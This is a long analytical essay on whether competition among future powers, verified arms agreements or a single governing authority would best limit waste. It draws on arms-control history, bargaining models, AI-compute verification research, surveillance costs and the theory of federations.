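In Assadi's view, three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong and stable defensive advantage. The third doesn't require any agreement. If neighbours can't conquer a territory however fast they grow, its local authorities can ignore competitive pressures and live as they like.

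Assadi offers the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as a possible precedent. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the major continents, but for a long time they couldn't reach the most remote islands. Until ships improved, the sea protected the islanders' way of life without any effort on their part. The people of North Sentinel Island still live apart, but they now depend partly on the restraint of a much stronger power, the Indian government, which forbids outsiders to land.

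A power that ignores its competitors while galaxies remain unclaimed will keep its home but lose those galaxies to them. Assadi accounts for this by suggesting that groups might compete hard at first and turn to their own values once they are safe, as the Eudaimonians do. He is unsure whether people would give up present consumption for such distant benefits.

Shields don't protect a territory from its own residents. Suppose that one mind in a trillion is a locust and that its copies multiply 1% faster each year than everyone else. Locusts would make up half the population in about 2,800 years. To prevent this, the local authorities must be able to find such minds and limit their growth. A defensive advantage therefore allows the government that controls competition to be local, but it doesn't remove the need for one.

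Assadi thinks advanced AI might make this kind of control possible. An AI system needn't age or die, so new generations with different views needn't replace it. It can store its values with error correction, and its owners can restore an earlier version if those values drift. Carlsmith is less sure, because selection acts on ideas and institutions as well as minds, and stopping it everywhere might also end growth and learning.

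Strong defences protect bad governments too. If one territory fills up with locusts, or its rulers become cruel, its neighbours can't do much about it.

Even rare conquests add up over long periods. Suppose one power accepts a one-in-a-million chance per century of losing everything, while its neighbour spends enough on shields to reduce the chance to one in a billion. Over a billion years, the neighbour has a 99% chance of surviving, while the first power has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The survivors would mostly be powers that cared about safety more than seemed reasonable in any given century. Competition can therefore select for powers that value security, even where borders never move enough to select for growth.

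How much that matters depends on how much output the extra safety takes. If each tenfold cut in risk took another 0.1% of a power's output, the neighbour would use only 0.3% more on security than the first power and could do as it liked with the rest. If each cut took 10%, the difference would be 30%. The pressure might also ease in the very distant future, at least for any galaxy group with a single owner, once cosmic expansion has separated the groups from one another. Shulman suggested that a power that doubts it can hold its territory for that long could instead use its resources quickly. It would then give up the extra computation that lower temperatures would allow if it spread their use over trillions of years.

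Assadi's lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future is the product of three probabilities: that there is no world government, that there is no strong coordination given no world government, and that there is no strong defensive advantage given neither of those. With invented values of 70%, 60% and 20%, the bound is about 8%. But if a defensive advantage fails to stop selection half of the time, for any of the reasons above, the last factor rises from 20% to 60% and the result is about 25%. A world government or a treaty could also fail to stop selection, which would raise the probability further.

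### What would a locust world contain?

How bad it would be for locusts to win depends partly on what they would be like. Carlsmith thinks the word "locusts" makes them sound more mindless than they would have to be. They would need to build spaceships and outwit intelligent competitors, so they would probably keep learning. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, a locust world would contain a lot of consciousness. He is more doubtful that it would contain pleasure or beauty. In general, he expects that if competition rewards only one of two different things, the other will fade, even if they started out closely linked.

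Millidge's talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) makes a more hopeful case from biology. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has taken over. When one species becomes very common, all the others benefit from specializing against it, which keeps many types alive. Carlsmith similarly doubts that competitiveness has a single scale, since A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. A type that does best on an empty frontier might do badly in a crowded galaxy.

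Millidge also argues that kindness came from competition. Groups whose members helped each other could defeat people who fought alone, so evolution favoured affection, along with anger at cheats. For this to happen again, he says, agents should have roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, and some way to communicate. They should also meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. Finally, they can't be too clever. People follow rules such as "don't steal" because working out when stealing would benefit them is too hard, and an agent that could always do the calculation wouldn't need the rule.

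Powers around different stars would probably meet few of these conditions. They would live long enough to deal with each other many times, but a single exchange of messages could take thousands of years, and there may be little worth shipping over such distances. Powers within one territory seem more likely to meet the conditions, at least if they are equals. In both settings, the weak would gain little, because they can't return a favour or punish a cheat. People are often kind to one another but still treat farm animals very badly, which suggests that kindness that evolved through reciprocity may not extend to those who can't reciprocate.

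A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that unchecked locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, based on an estimate that space is about 80% likely to be defense-dominant. This in effect assumes that all of the value would be lost if space isn't defense-dominant, and none if it is.

But a defensive advantage also protects whatever the locusts reach first. The table holds the 80% fixed and varies two other assumptions: the share of a defense-dominant universe that locusts claim, and how good their use of it is compared with a good civilization's.

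| Share locusts claim first | Loss if their world is worthless | Loss if it is a quarter as good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 28% | 21% |
| 50% | 60% | 45% |

If life among locusts contained more suffering than happiness, the losses would be higher than those in the middle column. They would be lower if other powers could hold some territory even where attackers have the advantage. The largest differences in the table come from how much the locusts claim first, which depends on how many exist when the race begins. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require limits on creating such agents, although he also finds the power needed to enforce those limits frightening.

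## Can verified agreements replace arms and shields?

Powers that want to spend less on security without being ruled by anyone could agree to limit their arms. For such an agreement to last, each power must be able to check that the others are complying without learning anything that would help it attack them. Cheating must also be unprofitable, even for a power willing to cheat.

States have seldom met all of these conditions at once. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state that has disarmed can prove it by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but that states rarely do so because the inspectors would learn too much. In their view, fear of cheating therefore doesn't explain by itself why states so seldom meet these conditions.

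### When inspections help an attacker

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can try to arm in secret, and the other can respond with war or an arms race. (Similar results hold when both can arm.) In any period, a secret attempt succeeds with probability q. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability m. The first state complies if

δ[q + m(1 − q)]S ≥ δq(A − F) − c

S is what the two states save together by avoiding conflict. A is what the first state would have once armed, F is what it would have if the deal collapsed, c is the cost of one attempt, and δ is the weight the first state gives to the next period. The left side is the reward for complying multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

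Suppose δ is 0.95 and the two states have 20 units of future value to divide. If the deal collapses, the conflict destroys 3 units, leaving the inspecting state with 9 and the other with 8. A state that armed in secret would get 14, and each attempt uses up 0.1.

| Chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | Detection rate needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21% |
| 30% | 38% |
| 50% | 93% |
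| Above 52% | No rate is high enough |

Coe and Vaynman exclude cases like the last row by assuming that periods are short, so a state can't arm much before its rival reacts. They then prove that if inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, some deal is always possible, no matter how strong the temptation to cheat.

Real inspections also reveal other things, such as weak points in a base's defences. In the first row of the table, a deal can hold as long as this knowledge raises what the inspecting state expects from a conflict, which is 9 without it, to no more than about 10.9. Above that limit, under any division of the 20 units, either the inspecting state would rather attack while it has the knowledge or the other state would rather expel the inspectors. If inspections must reveal more than this limit allows to catch cheating, the two states keep arming, although both would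 be better off with a deal.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that had concealed the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office guarded him, so inspections could endanger him. Captured recordings of his meetings show officials discussing this danger. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

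Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. The same powers failed to limit air forces, since factories that made airliners could soon make bombers, and only intrusive inspections could have verified a limit. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed that its military stocks were dangerously low, giving France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

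Cold War negotiators also made most of their agreements about weapons that each side could count from outside. Talks on freezing missile forces failed in 1964, but similar talks led to SALT I in 1972, after satellites made missile silos easy to count. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered mobile launchers, which satellites could miss. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they couldn't accept the same inspections at home. They settled for more limited checks, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

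According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. These rivals had other reasons to arm, so the figure doesn't measure how much the danger of inspections has cost. But the pattern of what they managed to limit is hard to explain if fear of cheating was the only obstacle.

Powers around different stars would face the same problem, though perhaps less severely. Inspectors' reports on the position of a rival's habitats would be out of date by the time they reached home, and at technological maturity there would be few secret designs left to steal. But observers with telescopes often couldn't tell whether a rival's lasers were moving power or preparing for war, much as nobody in 1930 could separate civilian from military aircraft production.

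### Checking without looking

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect each side and report only whether it complies. Researchers studying possible agreements on AI are trying to build technical tools that could play a similar role. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that such tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

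*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device on every cable into or out of a data centre. It computes hashes of the traffic, short fingerprints that don't reveal the data, and sends only these to the inspector. The inspector can later pick some hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspector. Optical splitters give each side its own copy of the signals, so neither has to trust the other's processors. The researchers expect the equipment to be a negligible expense for a large data centre, but nobody has yet tested the whole design.

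Spot checks like these can take very little work. If a fraction f of an operator's records are false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With 3,200 checks, the inspector has a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records, whether it runs one building or a galaxy. But in a galaxy the size of the Milky Way, 0.1% is about 200 million stars. To have the same chance of catching a power that misreports a single star, the inspector would need about 640 billion checks.

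Spot checks work only on what a power has declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden computers is the part of an AI agreement most likely to fail. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with about 10,000 advanced chips by its large cooling equipment. One with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those of a hotel or supermarket. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner is trying to hide it.

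Research is even harder to police. Scher (2026) reports in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that developers needed fewer than eight advanced chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two recent AI models. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. This problem would fade at technological maturity. For now, international proposals depend on technical tools that aren't good enough for governments to rely on, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

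Detection also won't deter violations unless someone acts on it. The think tank NIPP (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States has often tolerated violations to protect the negotiating process. Better monitoring will do little to change the behaviour of a power that expects its violations to be tolerated.

### Why a long future makes bargaining harder

Even when an agreement would be easy to check and enforce, the parties still have to choose its terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models this as a standoff between two states. Both prefer either of two deals to no deal, but each holds out for the one that favours it until the other gives in. Patient states put more weight on the future, which makes a deal easier to enforce because cheating would sacrifice later cooperation. It also gives each state more reason to hold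 out, because it values the future benefits of better terms more highly.

Suppose that cooperation produces 1 unit a year to divide. State 1's favourite deal gives it a share x, and state 2's favourite gives state 1 only y. While they argue, they lose c₁ and c₂ a year. If they don't agree at once, the average wait is

(x − y) / (ρ[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where ρ is the yearly rate at which they discount the future. If the choice is between a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split, and each state loses 0.5 a year while they argue, the wait is about 11 years when ρ is 1%. When ρ is one in a million, it is about 111,000 years.

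By the states' own reckoning, each wait loses a tenth of what immediate cooperation would have been worth, which is exactly the value of the difference they are arguing over. An observer who counts all years equally would care more about the length of the wait. A wait of 111,000 years is only about 0.01% of a billion years, but if ρ were one in a billion, the wait would take up 11% of that billion years. Fearon's model also has equilibria in which one side gives in immediately, and real negotiators can usually find compromises between two deals, so these figures illustrate a risk more than they predict how long states would wait.

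In 2026, the United States and Russia know how to count each other's nuclear weapons but haven't agreed on terms for limiting them. New START, which capped each country's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550, expired in February. This left them without a bilateral limit on such weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). The two countries had reportedly agreed informally to do nothing drastic for six months. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main provisions, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

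China has less reason to accept limits. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement included no steps towards limits. Trump said that morning that when he asks China to stop building weapons, China asks whether he will cut 2,000 American ones. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

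This looks like Fearon's contest, with each side holding out for terms that might last for decades. But the war in Ukraine had already damaged relations, so the case isn't a clean test of his argument. On-site inspections under New START had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Software agents might be able to make promises that people and states can't. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before it acts. For example, two powers that meet once, and would each normally arm whatever the other did, could both submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, disarm; otherwise, arm". Both would then disarm. A power that submitted anything else would face an armed opponent, so neither gains by switching.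 The agreement holds without repeated meetings or outside punishment.

Tennenholtz showed that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself. Under the identical-program rule, one extra space in the code would end cooperation, but later researchers designed programs that cooperate whenever they can prove that the other will. A more lasting difficulty is that the powers still have to choose among the many possible outcomes, which brings back Fearon's bargaining problem.

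They also have to know that the code they are reading is the code that will control the weapons. A power could display a peaceful program and run another one elsewhere. Checking this means inspecting hardware, and Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary who has tampered with a chip. Like inspections, publishing code can also be dangerous, because a defender's program might contain its plans for dodging an attack.

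Carl Shulman's paper *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* applies similar hopes to a race between states to build machines that can rapidly improve themselves. Each state has a reason to hurry and neglect safety, but they all share the risk of an accident, which gives them a reason to reach an agreement. Shulman suggests that states might be able to jointly build machines whose motives both sides have checked, and use them to monitor or enforce a treaty. The parties would then have to trust only these machines, and not everything that each of them already owns.

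### Gaining from a threat that nobody carries out

Perfectly reliable promises would not necessarily make bargaining fair. A three-step game from an online debate in 2026 shows why. At most one of two players, A and B, can win, and the winner gets 3. B gets nothing if A wins, but A still gets 2 if B wins, because A cares about more than its own success. If both lose, both get 0.

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same choices, and pressing now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

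| Choice | Expected payoff to A at the first step | Expected payoff to B at the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Pass | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Surrender | 2 | 0 |

B would press at the second step, since 1.8 is more than 1.5. Passing would therefore give A only a 60% chance of getting 2, which is worth 1.2. Surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders at once and B wins without either side pressing a button or taking any risk.

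A has the same button as B but can't profit from using it. This is a problem for Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, because the more a player minds shared ruin, the less it gains by copying a rival's threats. B would refuse a treaty to remove both buttons, because without them it would expect only 1.5, while A would expect 2.5.

Threats can also use up resources before anyone makes them. If B didn't have a button, A would pass and B would expect 1.5. B would therefore spend up to 1.5, half the value of winning, to get a button. Among galactic powers, that could mean building weapons whose only purpose is to make ruin possible.

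A could take the advantage from B if it could bind itself first. Suppose A irrevocably promises to press its button unless B gives up its own. B would get nothing by refusing and 1.5 by agreeing, so it would agree. But this works only if B learns of A's promise before making one like it. Two powers thousands of light-years apart could each bind themselves without knowing that the other had done so, and then both would have to carry out their threats.

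### How far apart can partners be?

Distance also delays punishment. Suppose that a cheater gains g a year until its partner's response takes effect after T years, and from then on loses ℓ a year compared with having complied. With a discount rate of ρ, its gains are worth g(1 − e^(−ρT))/ρ and its losses ℓe^(−ρT)/ρ. The losses are at least as large, and the agreement holds, if

ρT ≤ ln(1 + ℓ/g)

Fearon's condition for enforcing a deal takes the same form.

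| Yearly loss from punishment compared with yearly gain from cheating (ℓ/g) | Longest delay at 1% a year | Longest delay at one in a million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 95,000 years |
| 1 | 69 years | 690,000 years |
| 10 | 240 years | 2.4 million years |

News of the cheating has to cross the distance between the powers, and so does any punishment. In the middle row, an agreement between powers that discount at 1% a year could therefore hold only if they were at most about 35 light-years apart, even if they noticed and responded as soon as the news arrived. At a discount rate of one in a million a year, an agreement could span the whole Milky Way. It could reach Andromeda, where the round trip takes 5 million years, only if the powers discounted at less than about one in 7 million a year. By the earlier bargaining formula, powers that patient would take about 800,000 years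 on average to settle on a 60–40 split if neither gave in at once.

Delay does less harm to self-defence than to punishment. Nothing travels faster than light, so the light from a rival's new weapons factories arrives before the weapons do. If the rival spends 50 years building up its forces, the defender gets at least 50 years' notice, however far away the rival is. It can use that time to rebuild shields it scrapped under the agreement, provided it sees the factories and recognizes what they are for.

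If a rival can hide its factories, other powers lose their warning that it is arming. An agreement can therefore remove the arms that powers hold for bargaining leverage, but not those they need to deter a surprise attack (Fearon's war constraint). They also need extra arms to counter whatever the rival might already have hidden.

Defenders also need shields against powers that refuse to sign or can't be bargained with. But verification can greatly reduce the number of powers a defender has to fear. In the earlier example, a defender had to spend half of its resources to withstand fifty determined enemies. If inspections or readable code could rule out an attack by forty-five of them, the defender would need to spend only 5%.

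## What would a single governing authority cost to run?

A singleton, unlike the parties to an arms agreement, would have no outside rivals within reach. It would still have to watch its own members, enforce its rules on them and settle who controls it. It would also have no rival to correct its mistakes.

Some of a single authority's spending on order would happen anyway, since independent powers need police and courts too. The cost of the authority is what it spends on order beyond what its members would have spent separately, plus whatever they lose by living under rules they don't like.

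### What states spend on internal order

In 2022, the governments of the European Union spent about 1.7% of output on what Eurostat calls public order and safety (police, courts, prisons and fire services) and about 1.3% on defence. In the United States, the Bureau of Justice Statistics put spending on police, courts and prisons at roughly $300 billion in 2017, which was about 1.6% of output and about half of military spending. Private security adds a smaller amount. The research firm Freedonia estimated the world market at about $180 billion in 2017, around a tenth of world military spending.

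China's domestic security budget has been larger than its official defence budget since about 2010. Adrian Zenz (2018) put it at 1.24 trillion yuan in 2017, nearly 19% more than defence. But this was only about 1.5% of China's output, a share no higher than in Europe or America. Most outside analysts also think the official defence figure is too low. SIPRI estimates military spending at about 1.7% of output, which is more than Zenz's figure for domestic security. Zenz's total leaves out some spending on surveillance technology, however, so it is unclear which was larger.

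East Germany went much further in watching its people. In 1989 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 people. Between 170,000 and 190,000 others informed for it, mostly part-time. The full-time staff made up only about 1% of the workforce, and some spied abroad or guarded leaders. The damage to society probably outweighed the wages. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) found that East German counties with more informants had lower trust and incomes long after reunification.

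The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev use a much broader measure, "guard labor", which covers work that maintains power and property instead of producing things. They estimated that guard labor made up about a quarter of the American labour force in 2002. Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, count occupations devoted to extracting work from others and find that these occupations' share rose from 19.5% in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017.

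Most of the workers in Bowles and Jayadev's count don't do policing. Econlib points out that supervisors are the largest group, and that the economist Douglass North thought supervisors add value by making property rights work. A factory would need them under any government. Quartz's *Is US inequality shown by the number of people who earn their living guarding other people's stuff?* reports a narrower count of 5.2 million Americans in 2011. That is under 4% of everyone employed, and it includes soldiers, weapons makers, firefighters and animal-control officers. A single governing authority would more plausibly need a few percent of the workforce as guards than a quarter of it.

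### What universal monitoring would cost

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines a surveillance system far more thorough than the Stasi's. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the footage in real time and passes anything suspicious to officers at monitoring stations, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output.

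He gives no breakdown of the $140, so it is better read as a target than as a forecast. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, it came to about $1.1 trillion, which was 1.2% of world output at market exchange rates and about 0.8% after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. On SIPRI's figures for 2025, it would be about 1% of output, or two fifths of military spending.

A year has 8,760 hours, so $140 leaves 1.6 cents per hour of footage to cover the tag, transmission, storage, computing and staff. Interpreting the footage is easier than it was in 2019. Schneier notes in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) that people can now ask an AI questions about video in ordinary language and get answers.

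Staff costs depend mainly on the number of false alarms. The table assumes that an officer takes ten minutes to review each one, works 1,800 hours a year and costs $20,000 a year.

| Hours of ordinary life per false alarm | Reviews per person per year | Officers needed worldwide | Yearly cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 | 67 million | $160 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 6.7 million | $16 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 670,000 | $1.60 |

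The officers alone would cost more than $140 if there were a false alarm every 100 hours, but their cost would hardly matter if there were one every 10,000 hours. Bostrom's figure is therefore plausible only if machines do nearly all the watching and rarely make mistakes.

Bostrom thinks the system could even save money, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. If the United States could cut this spending, which is 1.6% of output, by two thirds, the savings would pay for monitoring at 1% of output. Bostrom also expects more trust between people. The East German evidence suggests that surveillance reduces trust, although informants who betray their friends may damage it more than cameras do. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are always being recorded may become more guarded and conventional.

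A singleton that only had to prevent arms races would need much less monitoring than Bostrom's system, which he designed to stop any individual from destroying a city. He treats the ability to settle conflicts between states as a separate capacity, and preventing some of the dangers he describes requires only that capacity. To control fleets and arsenals, such an authority could monitor large factories and power supplies and leave most people unmonitored.

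The resources needed to monitor a civilization of software minds are much harder to estimate. If a monitor needed as much computing as the mind it watched, constant monitoring would take half of all computing. Checking each mind for one hour in a hundred would take about 1%, but a fast mind could do a lot in the other 99 hours.

### Governing people who want different things

Large states can spread the cost of administration, courts and defence over more taxpayers. Spolaore (2012) points out in *The Economics of Political Borders* that one world government would be the most efficient arrangement if nothing else mattered. But everyone in a state has to live under the same laws and foreign policy, and larger populations usually disagree more about what these should be. Alesina and Spolaore (1997) model this tradeoff in *On the Number and Size of Nations*.

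In a simple version, people live evenly spaced along a line of length 1, and the distance between two people measures how much their preferences differ. They form N equal countries, each with its government in the middle. If each government costs F and a person loses H for every unit of distance from the government, the average cost per person is

FN + H/(4N)

Adding governments raises the first term but lowers the second, because people live closer to their government. The total is lowest when N is ½√(H/F).

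Suppose F is 0.1% of world output and H is 10%. One world government would then cost 2.6% of output, nearly all of it from disagreement. Five governments would cost 1%, and ten would cost 1.25%. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, majority voting would produce about seven, which is too many, because people near a border want a government closer to their own views and don't consider what splitting costs everyone else.

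These figures exclude arms, which the five governments might need against each other. The model also assumes that a government decides everything for its people, which a singleton doesn't have to do. If it left 95% of what people disagree about to local governments, the loss from disagreement would fall from 2.5% to about 0.1%. The remaining disagreements could still be bitter, since they would include whether anyone may build weapons or create locusts.

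Size also helps minorities. Spolaore cites James Madison's argument that a majority finds it harder to impose its will in a large and varied republic. But an interstellar government would probably save very little on administration by being large, because a single star system could easily afford its own courts.

### Would a federation waste less on infighting?

A government that hands out resources gives its members something to fight over. Wärneryd (1997), in *Distributional Conflict and Jurisdictional Organization*, compared a unified state, in which all provinces compete directly for a prize, with a federation, in which regions compete first and the provinces of the winning region then compete with each other. He found that the federation wastes fewer resources on competition.

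Dasgupta and Gupta (2024), in *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests*, restate the model for two regions with p provinces each, using Tullock's formula with r = 1. In the federation, the final contest uses up (p−1)/p of the prize, and each province in it can expect to come away with only 1/p². Provinces therefore have little reason to fight for their region in the earlier contest, which uses up just 1/(2p²). Total dissipation is

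(p−1)/p + 1/(2p²)

compared with (2p−1)/(2p) in the unified state.

| Provinces in each region | Unified state | Federation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 90% | 82% |
| 50 | 99% | 98% |

With large regions the saving almost disappears, because the provinces of the winning region fight each other nearly as hard as before. More layers would reduce the total. If a million provinces competed in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, they would use up about 71% of the prize by the same calculation, compared with practically all of it in a single contest.

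Inderst, Müller and Wärneryd (2007), in *Distributional conflict in organizations*, apply this idea to companies with several divisions. Workers within a division have fewer rivals and a smaller prize to fight over. They also tend to leave the fight against other divisions to their colleagues, since everyone in the division shares the gain. Both effects reduce infighting, but this advantage can disappear if managers profit from the infighting, for example by taking bribes, because they then fight harder to enlarge their own division's budget.

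Wärneryd's result depends on settling the regional contest before the local ones begin. Münster (2004), in *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts*, assumes both happen at once. Dividing people into groups then makes no difference to the waste if the two kinds of contest are equally decisive and leave the same share of output open to capture. If people gain more from fighting other groups than from fighting within their own, dividing them increases the waste.

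Regions wouldn't choose the less wasteful order by themselves either. With two provinces per region, Dasgupta and Gupta's formulas give each province an expected 9.4% of the prize if both regions postpone their internal contests, and 6.3% if neither does. But if only one region postpones, its provinces get 5.6% each and the other region's provinces get 11.1% each. Both regions therefore hold their internal contests while fighting each other, and the federation wastes as much as a unified state. A central authority could get the saving only by fixing each region's share before the internal contests start.

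### The largest prize there could be

Control of the singleton would be worth more than anything the singleton hands out, because whoever held it could decide how the civilization used all its resources, and no outside power could take them back. If ten factions fought for control with r = 1, they would be willing to use up 90% of its value between them, although they couldn't use more than they owned. They would repeat the fight whenever the ruler changed. If the first winner ruled forever, there would be only one fight, but the prize would be larger because it would include control over the whole future.

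Real governments usually avoid most of this waste. According to the campaign-finance group OpenSecrets, the 2024 American federal elections cost about $16 billion, roughly 0.1% of what the federal government spends in two years. The winners couldn't keep the budget for themselves, and the losers could run again later. Such limits on power make control less valuable, which gives rivals less reason to fight for it.

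A secure rule of succession discourages challenges to the ruler. If everyone knows who rules next, and expects soldiers and officials to obey that person, a challenger gains almost nothing by raising an army. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) studied 961 European monarchs who ruled between 1000 and 1800, and found that rivals deposed fewer of them in states where the eldest son inherited. Rome had no such rule. More than twenty emperors held power between 235 and 284, and most of them died violently.

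Succession stays secure only while the people with weapons expect each other to follow the succession rule. A governing machine that never aged wouldn't need a successor, but factions could still fight over who was allowed to modify it. Before it was built, they might also fight over what goals to give it.

A ruler that doesn't share its subjects' quarrels may reduce fighting among them. In a separate paper, Dasgupta models two groups that care about both money and religion, along with a mercenary that cares only about money. Removing the mercenary increases conflict and leaves both groups worse off, even though each is then more likely to win. He thinks this helps explain why some multi-ethnic empires were peaceful for so long, and why ethnic violence often rose sharply when they broke up.

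### Enforcing rules across light years

Bostrom suggests that a global authority might keep some nuclear weapons in case a state tried to break away. The force a singleton needs depends on the offense-defense balance. An advantage for defenders makes its job harder, because subduing a rebel province takes k times as many arms as the rebels have.

Suppose that k is 10 and that the rebels put a tenth of their output each year into shields that don't wear out. Each year of preparation then adds a full year of the province's output to the force needed to defeat them. A garrison in the same star system that acted within a year would need weapons worth at most one year's output. A fleet from 100 light-years away would arrive at least 200 years after the rebellion began and would need weapons worth at least 200 years' output.

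An interstellar authority would therefore need force nearly everywhere. If a provincial garrison's weapons lasted a century, replacing them would take about 1% of the province's output each year, or 10% if k were 100. The garrison could manage with less if it already held the best defensive positions or controlled the factories that make shields.

The garrison might also join the rebels. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, asks why a governor and garrison would obey a capital even 25 light-years away, when replacements and supplies would take generations to arrive. If the capital were 50,000 light-years away, it would need at least 100,000 years to learn of a governor's mistake and correct it.

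The authority would probably do best with agents that share its goals, such as copies of one carefully tested AI. They could apply the same rules everywhere without waiting for orders, and under Bostrom's broad definition they would still form a singleton. But copies share the same flaws, so a trick that corrupted one might work on all of them. Any correction would also spread slowly, and until it reached every region, different regions would follow different versions of the rules.

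Even very reliable agents would sometimes fail. If each of ten billion settled systems had a one-in-a-million chance of rebelling per century, about 10,000 would rebel every century. Loyal neighbours would only have to stop the rebels from expanding, not reconquer them all, and this would take far fewer resources if defenders had the advantage. An authority that tolerated some isolated rebels would need far less force than one that insisted on obedience everywhere.

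### Would a government without rivals decay?

Hanson has argued that a world government could rot. Old software, firms and empires tend to become harder to change, and newer ones usually replace them, but nothing outside a world government could replace it. Replying to Bostrom in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) also warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom shares some of these concerns, and mentions "bureaucratic sclerosis" and the danger that a harmful ideology or special interest could capture a world government and never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way.

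Another comment on Overcoming Bias gives two historical examples. Rome stopped expanding because victorious generals threatened the emperor, and Ming China gave up its great ocean fleets and moved many communities away from the coast. The commenter thinks both states felt safe enough to choose stagnation. But both had dangerous neighbours, so neither shows how a government with no rivals would behave.

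Over a long enough future, even slow decay in the authority's effectiveness would matter more than its monitoring budget. An authority that lost 1% of its effectiveness every million years would have 37% left after 100 million years and almost none after a billion.

Automated institutions might not decay like this. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could keep institutions pursuing the same goals for millions of years or much longer, partly by storing those goals digitally and correcting errors. If a stored copy of the goals had a one-in-a-million chance of corruption each century, a single copy would almost certainly fail within a billion years. Three copies that repaired each other by majority vote every century would have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of failing over the same period, if their faults were independent.

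Error correction is a good way to keep rules from drifting, but it preserves bad rules as well as good ones. Factions will fight over the rules if the founders let later generations amend them, and everyone will have to live with the founders' mistakes if they don't. Automation could also remove a check on rulers, who now depend on soldiers and workers who might refuse to cooperate. In a note, Bostrom considers rulers with AI police and robot workers who could kill much of their own population without causing a revolt or an economic collapse. He adds that such rulers would often have less reason to kill, since they could stay rich and in power anyway.

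Independent powers with strong shields can decay too, but their citizens could at least see how other governments work and perhaps move to a better one. A singleton could keep some of this benefit by letting its provinces govern themselves differently, if it was willing to learn from the results.

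## Do these costs justify a single authority, leaving catastrophe aside?

Suppose rivalry uses up 1% of a civilization's output every year and a single authority could end it. Over a billion years, that would save 10 million years of output. The civilization could spend a million years of output on unifying itself and still get ten times as much back. Any one-time expense looks small next to a permanent loss, even if the rivals would never have gone to war.

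This argument depends on patience. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year values a permanent saving of 1% at about one year's output, so they should support unification only if it costs little. At a discount rate of one in a million a year, the same saving is worth 10,000 years' output.

### From Kant to the world state

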